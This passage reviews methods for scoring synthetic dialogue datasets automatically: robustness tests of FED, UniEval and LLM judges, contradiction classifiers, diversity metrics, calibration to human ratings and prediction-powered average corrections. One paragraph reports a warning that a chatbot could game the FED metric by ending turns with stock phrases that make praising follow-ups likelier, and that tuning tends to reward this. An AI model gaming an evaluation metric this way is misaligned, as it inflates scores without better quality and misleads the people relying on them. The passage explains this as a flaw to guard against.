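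A question that does not fit the data can distort the scores more. UniEval is a trained model that answers yes/no questions about a response, and its question about content refers to a fact that the speaker was given. *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) applied it to everyday conversations that came with no such facts. Removing that reference from the question raised the correlation with human ratings of overall quality from 0.236 to 0.337. GPTScore's dialogue prompts fit a conversation between two invented people just as poorly, because they ask about "the AI".

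Scores also vary with the choice of examples. In the study by Ohi and colleagues, GPT-3.5's improvement from 0.48 to 0.58 came entirely from swapping one set of eight examples for another. Scores for two datasets are therefore comparable only if both datasets were scored with the same instruction and examples.

### Defective replies that score well

Vasselli and colleagues also tested whether metrics rank a good human reply above a deliberately defective one. They made up to 20 defective replies for each of 160 conversations, in four groups:

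- the human reply with a speaker label such as "user:" in front
- a fixed reply such as "Hello" or "I don't know"
- the human reply with words missing, repeated or out of order, or without punctuation
- a repetition of something from the context, alone or before the human reply

The researchers tested UniEval and several prompted judges, but not FED or GPTScore. The table shows how often the defective reply did not get a lower score in everyday conversations. "Direct" means the judge wrote a rating, and "weighted" means the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, as G-Eval does.

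| Metric | Speaker label | Fixed reply | Ungrammatical | Repeated context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 7% | 6% | 3% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 11% | 4% | 6% | 48% |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 1% | 4% | 3% | 39% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 27% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% |

Correlation with human ratings did not predict these results. GPT-4o's direct ratings correlated slightly better with human ratings than its weighted ones did (0.562 against 0.526), but speaker labels made the direct ratings fail nine times as often. One reason is that direct ratings are whole numbers, so they often tie. Some judges also rated the content of a reply higher when it had a speaker label, which matters for synthetic dialogues because their transcripts often contain these labels.

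UniEval's bias toward repeated context almost disappeared on Topical-Chat, where the rate was 4%. Vasselli and colleagues think the longer replies there made repetition easier to spot, but UniEval was also trained on Topical-Chat data, which could explain the drop. Either way, a robust result on one dataset may not hold on another.

Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, came closer to testing GPTScore. They damaged whole dialogues, most of them from the FED dataset, and checked whether the score fell by more than a set threshold. The score was the normalised probability of "Yes" for open-weight models and a written rating for ChatGPT and PaLM 2. The first two rows of the table are based on coherence scores, and the others on engagingness scores.

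| Damage | Tulu-13B | Chimera-13B | LLaMA-2-Chat-13B | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utterances in the wrong order | 13.5% | 0% | 15.5% | 53.5% | 44.0% |
| Utterance replaced by another | 13.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 73.0% | 49.0% |
| Self-contradiction | 64.5% | 45.5% | 53.5% | 7.5% | 36.5% |
| Duplicated utterance | 23.5% | 15.0% | 66.5% | 9.5% | 23.0% |
| Generic utterance | 11.0% | 8.5% | 62.0% | 14.5% | 29.5% |

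No model detected every kind of damage. Tulu and ChatGPT had similar linear correlations with human coherence ratings on the FED dataset (0.668 and 0.650), yet ChatGPT detected shuffled dialogues four times as often. The 0.1 threshold may explain part of the gap. If a model gives every dialogue a yes-probability between 0.90 and 0.95, its score cannot fall by 0.1, even if it ranks every damaged dialogue below the original. This alone may explain Chimera's zeros.

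Mehri and Eskenazi warn that a system could game FED by producing replies likely to draw particular follow-up utterances. For example, a chatbot that ended every turn with "Isn't that interesting?" might make "Wow! Very interesting" more probable without becoming more interesting. They conclude that FED cannot replace human evaluation, but recommend using FED for validation and for tuning models. However, gaming is most likely during tuning, because tuning favours whatever raises the score. Filtering a synthetic dataset by its FED scores carries the same risk, even if nobody intends to game the metric.

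### Why likelihood misses contradictions

In an invented four-turn dialogue, Ana asks Ben what he does for a living, and he says he is a nurse. Ana asks whether he gets home late. Ben says he is usually back by four because his pupils leave at three.

Ben's last reply is fluent and answers the question. Only "pupils" conflicts with what he said before, so the scoring model should assign low probability to only a token or two. The table compares this reply with two consistent ones, using invented losses and a length of 16 tokens for each reply.

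| Reason in Ben's last reply | Loss from ordinary wording | Loss added by the contradiction | Total | Mean token loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His shift ends at three | 24 | 0 | 24 | 1.50 |
| His pupils leave at three | 24 | 4 | 28 | 1.75 |
| He stays for the neonatal handover | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2.00 |

The contradiction lowers a reply's likelihood less than the unusual wording does, so a likelihood score ranks the contradictory reply above a consistent but unusually worded one. The contradiction may lower the score even less if the scoring model is related to the generator, since the generator assigned "pupils" a high enough probability to produce it.

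A more direct method compares the two statements. *I like fish ♠, especially dolphins ♥* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECODE, a dataset for detecting contradictions in dialogue. Crowdworkers continued existing conversations so that the last utterance contradicted an earlier one, and marked the conflicting utterances. The researchers trained a classifier to estimate the probability that one utterance contradicts another. It pairs the last utterance with each earlier one by the same speaker, and the score is the highest probability among the pairs. In the example, one pair would be the utterances about Ben's job and his pupils.

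Nie and colleagues also trained a version that takes the whole conversation as input. It was slightly more accurate than the pairwise version on new human-written dialogues (96.9% against 93.2%) but much less accurate on conversations with chatbots (70.0% against 84.7%). It had apparently learned how contradictory endings tend to sound, since it was right only 34% of the time when the researchers deleted the earlier statements that created the contradiction, compared with 78% for the pairwise version.

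The 84.7% comes from a test in which half the dialogues contained a contradiction. In the full conversations, only 381 of 8,933 utterances contained one. The pairwise classifier found 74% of those, but only 24% of the utterances it flagged were contradictions, so it flagged about 280 correctly and 900 incorrectly. It was more useful for comparing chatbots, where its average scores had a linear correlation of 0.81 with the rate of contradictions people found.

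Nie and colleagues also used the classifier to choose the least contradictory of 40 candidate replies. The share of replies that the classifier flagged fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but the share that people considered contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%. A team that filters dialogues with a contradiction classifier therefore needs a separate check to measure how many contradictions remain.

Comparing only one speaker's utterances also misses contradictions between speakers, which were as common as self-contradictions in the SODA dialogues.

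*Addressing Inquiries about History* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that tries to draw out contradictions while two chatbots talk. It picks out names, places, dates and similar details from a chatbot's remarks and asks that chatbot about them. A model trained to recognise contradictions then compares the answer with the original remark. The resulting contradiction rates ranked four chatbots in the same order as three experts did. However, the program needs access to the chatbot, so it cannot check a finished dataset. It also probably wouldn't ask Ben about his job, since "nurse" is not a name.

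Wang and colleagues use a similar kind of model to measure coherence in synthetic dialogues. They count how often one turn entails the next, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. The rate was 47.3% with their full method and 32.1% without the planning step, and GPT-4 also rated the dialogues as more coherent with planning. But entailment is an odd standard for conversation, because an exact repetition of the previous turn always meets it and a good reply usually adds something that does not follow from that turn.

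### Diversity across a dataset

FED and GPTScore rate each dialogue separately, so they cannot detect repetition between dialogues. Measuring variety across the dataset requires comparing the dialogues with each other, or at least pooling their words.

Distinct-3 is the number of different three-word sequences in a dataset divided by the total number. If a dataset contains one dialogue with 100 sequences, all different, it scores 1. Adding a copy of that dialogue doubles the total without adding any new sequences, so the score falls to 0.5. Distinct-3 also tends to fall as a dataset grows, because common phrases recur, so only datasets of similar size can be compared fairly.

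Wang and colleagues compared four sets of 8,000 dialogues, each with about 8 million tokens. They also computed the entropy of the words,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*w*) log *p*(*w*),

where *p*(*w*) is the share of all words in the dataset that are the word *w*. Entropy is higher when a dataset uses many words with similar frequency. Their full method chooses related software tools for each dialogue and plans the conversation in advance.

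| Method | Distinct-3 | Entropy | GPT-4's coherence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.487 | 10.36 | 3.91 |
| Without planning | 0.436 | 10.14 | 3.72 |
| Without related tools | 0.339 | 9.82 | 3.88 |
| Without either | 0.308 | 9.75 | 3.66 |

Choosing tools at random lowered Distinct-3 by 30% but GPT-4's coherence rating by only 0.03, so a team that checked only coherence would have missed most of the loss.

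Random words would score very well on both Distinct-3 and entropy, so these metrics are useful only alongside a check on quality. They also measure variety in wording rather than ideas, so a hundred dialogues with the same plot in different words could get high scores.

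## Calibrating the scores against human ratings

A team with some human ratings can use them to adjust an automatic score in three ways. It can choose the follow-up utterances or prompts whose scores agree best with the ratings. It can fit a function that converts a raw score into an expected rating. Or it can measure the score's average error on a rated sample and subtract that error from the average score for the whole dataset.

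| Adjustment | What it can improve | What it does not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing follow-ups or prompts | The ranking of dialogues | What a given score means |
| Fitting a function to one score | The match between a dialogue's score and its rating | The ranking, if the function always rises |
| Correcting the average | The dataset's average, with an error range | The scores of single dialogues |

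Kawamoto and colleagues chose follow-ups for FED in this way, but most work on fitting functions and correcting averages concerns prompted judges. No study appears to have calibrated GPTScore. Fu and colleagues evaluated it by correlation, which does not measure how high the scores are.

### Choosing FED's criteria for each dataset

Kawamoto and colleagues tested whether FED and FULL, the variant that scores only five complaints, work outside the FED dataset. They used conversations from two competitions in which people had rated chatbots:

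| Dataset | Language | Dialogues | Systems | Average utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | English | 568 | 7 | 11.45 |
| DC3 Open | Japanese | 239 | 5 | 30 |
| DC3 Situation | Japanese | 296 | 6 | 30 |

ConvAI2 and DC3 Open consist of small talk. In DC3 Situation, the chatbot has to politely decline an older acquaintance's request to organise an alumni party. The first author translated the follow-ups into Japanese by hand.

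The researchers also tried several changes to FED. Conditional scoring counts only the follow-up's tokens, as FULL does, but keeps all of FED's follow-ups. Selection keeps only the subset of FED's 18 criteria that agrees best with the human ratings. They tested selection with two-fold cross-validation, choosing the criteria on one half of the dialogues and computing the correlation on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. This avoided testing a selection on the same ratings that produced it.

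| Method | ConvAI2 | DC3 Open | DC3 Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FED | 0.229 | -0.283 | 0.278 |
| FED, conditional | 0.091 | 0.279 | 0.297 |
| FED, conditional, praise only | -0.084 | 0.302 | -0.010 |
| FED, conditional, complaints only | 0.086 | -0.296 | 0.258 |
| FED, selected criteria | 0.266 | 0.485 | 0.249 |
| FED, conditional, selected criteria | 0.275 | 0.585 | 0.315 |
| FULL | 0.040 | -0.018 | 0.279 |

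FULL's correlation with human ratings was 0.69 on the FED dataset, which its designers used to choose its follow-ups, but close to zero on two of these three datasets. The original FED tended to give higher scores to the open Japanese conversations that people rated lower. If FED's score mostly reflects how unpredictable a conversation is, it is not surprising that the correlation changes sign, because people may like unpredictable conversations in one setting and dislike them in another.

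Conditional scoring corrected the sign of the correlation on DC3 Open, where the scoring model stayed the same. On ConvAI2 the correlation fell, but the scoring model also changed from DialoGPT to Blender, so the drop may have come from the new model.

The two Japanese tracks needed different follow-ups, even though they shared a language and a scoring model. Praise was useful only on the Open track, where complaints were misleading, and complaints were useful only on the Situation track. The wording of the follow-ups also matters, since no correlation rose above 0.04 when the researchers used the name of each criterion as the follow-up.

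Conditional scoring with selected criteria gave the best result on every dataset. The improvement was large on DC3 Open, but on ConvAI2 it was only 0.046 over the original FED, and on DC3 Situation only 0.018 over conditional scoring with all the criteria.

The selections themselves were unstable:

| Dataset | Chosen on one half | Chosen on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | Interesting, engaging, semantically appropriate, understandable, likeable | Interesting |
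| DC3 Open | Specific, relevant, fluent | Interesting, specific, correct, fluent |
| DC3 Situation | Interesting, specific, correct, fluent, depth | Specific, relevant, semantically appropriate, depth, understanding |

Kawamoto and colleagues suggest that this is because many criteria overlap. Chance probably plays a part too. Eighteen criteria allow 262,143 combinations, and each half of DC3 Open has only 120 dialogues, so some combinations will fit well by luck.

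None of the six selections includes coherence, diversity or consistency. The researchers were matching one human score per conversation, so a selected version of FED estimates how much people liked the conversation overall and can't support a separate claim about coherence.

They also ranked the competing systems by their average scores and compared the result with the ranking by human ratings:

| Method | ConvAI2 (7 systems) | DC3 Open (5) | DC3 Situation (6) |
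|---|---|---|---|
| FED | 0.71 | -0.50 | 0.37 |
| FED, conditional, selected criteria | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| FULL | -0.04 | -0.30 | 0.89 |

On ConvAI2, scores that correlated at 0.275 with human ratings of single dialogues correlated at 0.86 with ratings of systems. But the system-level correlations are based on very few systems. A rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 with seven systems, or about 0.89 with six, to differ reliably from zero, and neither FED's 0.71 nor the selected version's 0.77 does. The perfect ranking of five systems had a 1 in 120 probability of occurring by chance.

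If both halves contained dialogues from the same systems, as they would after a random split, the experiment also doesn't show that the selected criteria would work for a new system. Kawamoto and colleagues think a small number of ranked dialogues might be enough to choose criteria, but they left this to future work.

### Rewriting a judge's instructions

For a prompted judge, the equivalent of choosing follow-ups is choosing the text of the prompt. An early example is AutoCalibrate, the method of Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*. It works in four steps:

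1. Show GPT-4 a few texts with their human ratings and ask it to infer the scoring criteria. Repeat this with different examples to get many drafts.
2. Use each draft to rate the human-rated texts, and keep the drafts that correlate best with the human ratings.
3. Show GPT-4 the texts on which a draft disagreed most with people, and ask it to revise the draft.
4. Keep the version with the highest correlation.

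One revision added that a fluent summary should have the right format and not be, for example, a list of bullet points. The correlation for fluency rose from 0.62 to 0.64.

The table shows the average rank correlations with human ratings for GPT-4 without written criteria and for GPT-4 with the criteria that AutoCalibrate produced.

| Texts | No criteria | AutoCalibrate |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (Newsroom) | 0.578 | 0.638 |
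| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.493 | 0.529 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.344 | 0.382 |
| Summaries checked for invented facts | 0.643 | 0.703 |

On Newsroom, drafting criteria accounts for 0.036 of the gain and revising them for 0.024. Liu and colleagues did not test dialogues. They compared AutoCalibrate with GPTScore on restaurant descriptions, where AutoCalibrate averaged 0.37 and GPTScore 0.29. Because the two used different models, this comparison doesn't show how better prompts would affect GPTScore.

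The method optimizes only for higher correlation with human ratings, so its scores could still be too high or too low, even though it has "calibrate" in its name.

### Fitting a function from score to rating

To make a score mean something in human terms, one can look up what people said about dialogues with similar scores. Suppose that a team has normalised yes-probabilities for the coherence of 100 dialogues, and that people have judged whether each dialogue is coherent. The figures are invented:

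| Average yes-probability in group | Dialogues | Coherent according to people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 20 | 9 (45%) | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 30 | 18 (60%) | 0.30 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 42 (84%) | 0.14 |

A dialogue in the top group has about an 84% chance of being coherent, not 98%. The average gap, weighted by the number of dialogues, is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.21. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error, and it is zero for a perfectly calibrated score.

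The team can now replace each yes-probability with the percentage for its group. These percentages are uncertain, since 42 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 92%. If the team wants 90% of the dialogues it keeps to be coherent, keeping only the top group probably won't be enough.

If the human ratings are on a scale instead of yes-or-no, one can fit a straight line, an S-shaped curve or a series of steps that never go down (isotonic regression). A rising function keeps the dialogues in the same order, though steps create ties. Fitting therefore can't fix a score that barely correlates with human ratings, such as FED's for consistency. The best-fitting function would give nearly every dialogue the average rating.

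A calibration function fitted on one dataset can also slope the wrong way for another. FED's scores correlated negatively with human ratings on DC3 Open, so a line fitted there would predict lower ratings for higher scores. On ConvAI2, where the correlation was positive, the same line would reverse a ranking that was roughly right.

A flexible function needs plenty of ratings. In the Honda study of group discussions, Ebubechukwu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's by fitting both a line and an S-shaped curve. The curve raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.96. They treat the curve as the better model, but it apparently had only six points to fit, and a curve with several adjustable parameters will usually pass close to six points.

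Calibration also holds only for the standard that the raters applied. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) calibrates a prompted judge's verdicts on retrieved documents. The calibrated verdicts have an expected calibration error against human grades of 0.054 under one definition of a passing grade, but 0.167 and 0.187 under two others. A probability that a dialogue is "coherent" could be just as misleading if the raters were stricter or more lenient than the dataset's users.

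A fitted function can use more than the evaluator's score. In *Quantitative LLM Judges*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025) predict human scores from an LLM judge's rating and its written explanation. Extra inputs like these let the fit change the ranking as well as the scale.

### LLM-Rubric: one judge model, 24 human judges

*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) calibrates a prompted model's ratings of synthetic dialogues. It does not calibrate FED or GPTScore, but it starts from the probabilities of short answers, as GPTScore does when scoring whole dialogues.

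The dialogues are between a user and an assistant about Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. GPT-3.5 generated them by five methods, which differed in whether the assistant had documents to consult and how it found them. Each method produced one dialogue on each of 50 topics, for a total of 250. Three judges from a trained pool of 24 rated each dialogue, which gave 741 usable sets of ratings. The judges answered nine questions, mostly on a scale of 1 to 4, about naturalness, citations, redundancy, conciseness, the number of turns and their overall satisfaction.

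The method predicts how satisfied a particular person would be:

1. Ask GPT-3.5 the same nine questions about the dialogue, and record the probability of each possible answer.
2. Feed all these probabilities into a small neural network. Some of its parameters are the same for all 24 people, and others are specific to one person.
3. The network outputs the probability that this person would choose each rating. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is the predicted rating.

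The network trains first on the answers to all nine questions and then only on satisfaction. Hashemi and colleagues tested it on synthetic dialogues held out from training, again with cross-validation. They also tested it on 223 real conversations, in which 13 of the same people talked to three of the systems and rated the results.

The error in the table is the root-mean-square error, roughly the typical distance between predicted and actual ratings. The correlation is the rank correlation.

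| Prediction of satisfaction | Error, synthetic | Correlation, synthetic | Error, real | Correlation, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average rating | 0.82 | – | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's most likely rating | 0.984 | 0.161 | 1.186 | 0.123 |
| GPT-3.5's probability-weighted rating | 0.856 | 0.217 | 0.901 | 0.141 |
| Calibrated, satisfaction question only | 0.801 | 0.196 | 0.784 | 0.218 |
| Calibrated, all nine questions | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.422 | 0.347 |

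Without calibration, GPT-3.5 did worse than simply giving every dialogue the average rating. Calibrating its answer to the satisfaction question alone reduced the error on synthetic dialogues but didn't improve the ranking. Using its answers to the other eight questions as well produced the large gains.

However, the published errors and correlations don't fit together. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.82, as the first row implies, a prediction with a linear correlation of *r* can't have an error below 0.82 × √(1 − *r*²). The full method's linear correlation on synthetic dialogues was 0.401, so its error should be at least 0.75. The published error of 0.396 would require a correlation of about 0.88. Computing the correlation separately for each person might explain part of the gap, but Hashemi and colleagues don't describe doing so. Both measures show an improvement, but until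 someone explains the discrepancy, the modest correlation is the safer one to rely on.

The network's probabilities were well calibrated on synthetic dialogues, with a smoothed expected calibration error below 0.05 for each rating from 1 to 4.

The parameters for individual people mattered more than any other part of the network's design. Without them, the error on real conversations rose from 0.422 to 0.601 and the linear correlation fell from 0.350 to 0.198. The network has no such parameters for future users, which is a drawback for anyone publishing a dataset. Hashemi and colleagues suggest averaging the predictions for a fixed group of trusted judges.

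GPT-3.5's uncalibrated answers were almost useless for some questions, such as redundancy, where their linear correlation with people's ratings of real conversations was 0.030. Calibration raised this to 0.279 by using the answers to the other questions. A calibrated redundancy score may therefore contain little direct evidence of repetition, and it could fail on dialogues where repetition doesn't occur with other faults.

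When the researchers gave the network each person's own answers to the other eight questions, the linear correlation for satisfaction on real conversations rose to 0.717. This suggests that improving the scoring model's answers would help more than improving the network.

The method performed reasonably well with 20% of the training data, about 150 sets of ratings, and its performance levelled off at 80% to 100%. The real conversations covered the same subject and involved the same people and systems as the training data, so they are a weak test of how well the method transfers. Hashemi and colleagues did not test other domains.

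### Combining many metrics

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings to choose the metrics for a new task. The program writes 17 prompted judges and picks the 30 most relevant metrics from these and a bank of 48 existing ones. It then uses regression to find the five that best predict the human ratings, and weights them accordingly. The bank includes perplexity and a version of UniEval for dialogue, but neither FED nor GPTScore.

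The researchers measured agreement with human ratings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With Qwen3-32B as the judge model, AutoMetrics beat an ordinary prompted judge by 0.382 to 0.272 on product descriptions, but only by 0.342 to 0.334 on the helpfulness of chatbot replies. With GPT-4o-mini, the best single metric from the bank did about as well as AutoMetrics on chatbot replies (0.327 against 0.324).

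Ryan and colleagues varied the number of human ratings on three datasets and found that about 80 were enough. With fewer, the regression may pick metrics that match the ratings by coincidence, so by default the program uses only the judges it has written. The researchers also found that performance drops when one model creates the judges and another runs them. They recommend repeating the whole procedure when a better model comes out.

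A team could add FED or GPTScore values to such a regression and use the weights to check whether these scores contribute anything beyond a prompted judge. The FED criteria with only complaints have nearly identical scores, so it would be hard to estimate a separate weight for each.

### A range for each dialogue

A calibrated score can still be far off for a particular dialogue. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore uses conformal prediction to give a range instead of a single rating. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) applies the same method to ratings from several judges.

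The simplest version uses the sizes of past errors. Suppose a team has human ratings for 100 dialogues that it did not use to fit its predictions. It predicts a rating for each dialogue and sorts the 100 errors by size, ignoring sign. For a 90% range, it takes the 91st smallest error, because 0.9 × 101 rounds up to 91. If that error is 0.8, a new dialogue with a predicted rating of 3.4 gets a range of 2.6 to 4.2.

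On average, at least 90% of such ranges will contain the human rating, however the errors are distributed. This guarantee requires the new dialogues to come from the same source as the rated ones. If the metric is weak, the ranges will be too wide to be useful, covering most of the scale, but their width will show that the metric is weak.

### Correcting a dataset's average

A team that only wants to report an average doesn't need an accurate score for every dialogue. It needs to know how far off the scores are on average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the correction, known as prediction-powered inference:

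corrected average = average automatic score − average error on the rated sample,

where the error for a dialogue is its automatic score minus its human rating.

Suppose a team has 2,000 synthetic dialogues, each with an automatic coherence score from 1 to 5. The team picks 100 at random and has people rate them.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Average automatic score, all 2,000 dialogues | 4.20 |
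| Average automatic score, the 100 rated dialogues | 4.25 |
| Average human rating, the same 100 dialogues | 3.80 |
| Average error | 0.45 |
| Standard deviation of the errors | 0.70 |

Subtracting the correction of 0.45 from the uncorrected average of 4.20 gives 3.75. The standard error of the corrected average is about 0.70/√100 = 0.07, so the 95% interval is 3.75 ± 1.96 × 0.07, or 3.61 to 3.89.

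The full uncertainty formula has a second term for the 2,000 automatic scores, which applies if they are a sample of what the generator could write. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.60, so this term adds 0.60²/2,000 = 0.00018 to a variance of 0.0049 and barely changes the interval.

The team could also ignore the automatic scores and use only the 100 human ratings. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 0.80, the result is 3.80 ± 0.16. Using the automatic scores as well narrows the interval only to ±0.14, even though these figures imply a fairly good linear correlation of about 0.53 between the scores and the ratings.

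With a weaker metric, subtracting the average error makes the estimate less precise. The remedy is to give the automatic scores less weight. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a version that estimates this weight from the data, near 0 for a useless judge and near 1 for an accurate one. The next table keeps the same standard deviations and changes only the correlation:

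| Correlation with human ratings | Human ratings only | Full correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | ±0.16 | ±0.17 | ±0.15 |
| 0.53 | ±0.16 | ±0.14 | ±0.13 |
| 0.90 | ±0.16 | ±0.07 | ±0.07 |

FED's coherence scores had a correlation of 0.251 with human ratings on its own dataset, which corresponds to the first row. At that correlation, 2,000 automatic scores add almost nothing to 100 human ratings.

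FED and raw GPTScore values aren't on a scale of 1 to 5, so a team can't subtract human ratings from them. Instead, it can use the 100 dialogues to fit a straight line that predicts ratings from scores, then average the predictions over all 2,000. This has nearly the same effect as the weighted correction.

All these intervals rely on approximations that become unreliable in small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites a finding that the correction can do worse than human ratings alone when there are very few ratings, and its software requires at least 15. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the correction to search results. It corrects for the judges' bias statistically, whereas most earlier work tried to build better judges.

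### When the rated sample comes from elsewhere

The correction assumes that the average error is the same in the rated sample as in the rest of the dataset. Choosing the rated dialogues at random from the dataset makes this approximately true, but using ratings of dialogues from another generator or domain does not.

Suppose the 100 rated dialogues in the example came from an older generator, and the metric overrates the new generator's dialogues by only 0.10, perhaps because their wording is less predictable to the scoring model. The true average would then be 4.20 − 0.10 = 4.10, but the team would still report 3.75, with an interval of 3.61 to 3.89 that excludes the true average. Rating more of the older dialogues would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

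The average error can change even if the judge behaves exactly as before. Say that a judge passes 90% of coherent dialogues and 30% of incoherent ones. In the rated sample, 80% of the dialogues are coherent, and in the new dataset only 40%:

| | Rated sample | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Truly coherent | 80% | 40% |
| Passed by the judge | 78% | 54% |
| Average error | -2 points | +14 points |

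Subtracting the sample's error of −2 points from 54% gives 56%, far from the true 40%. A correction based on the pass rates of coherent dialogues (90%) and incoherent ones (30%) works better here. It gives the true share of coherent dialogues, (0.54 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.40.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a corrected estimate that stays unbiased when the two datasets differ, provided that the judge's pass rates for coherent and incoherent dialogues (90% and 30% in this example) are the same in both. A new generator can easily violate this assumption. If the judge shares the generator's tendencies and passes 60% of the generator's incoherent dialogues, it will pass 72% of the new dataset, and the formula will estimate that 70% of the dialogues are coherent when the true share is 40%.

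The safest course is to rate some dialogues from every generator and domain in the dataset. Comparing generators requires more ratings. If 100 ratings are spread evenly over five generators, each has only 20, and in the first example the interval for a single generator would widen from ±0.14 to about ±0.31. Restoring ±0.14 for every generator would take 500 ratings in total.

*ProactBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants anticipate users' needs, checks its judge against human ratings of 60 items, 12 from each of five models. The sample has nearly equal numbers of items that the judge had passed, partly passed and failed. This balance helps show where the judge goes wrong, but the sample's average error would not apply to the full results unless one weighted each group by its share of those results. The same is true of the 600 human-rated dialogues in MEDAL, which the researchers chose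 for a balance of faults and scores.
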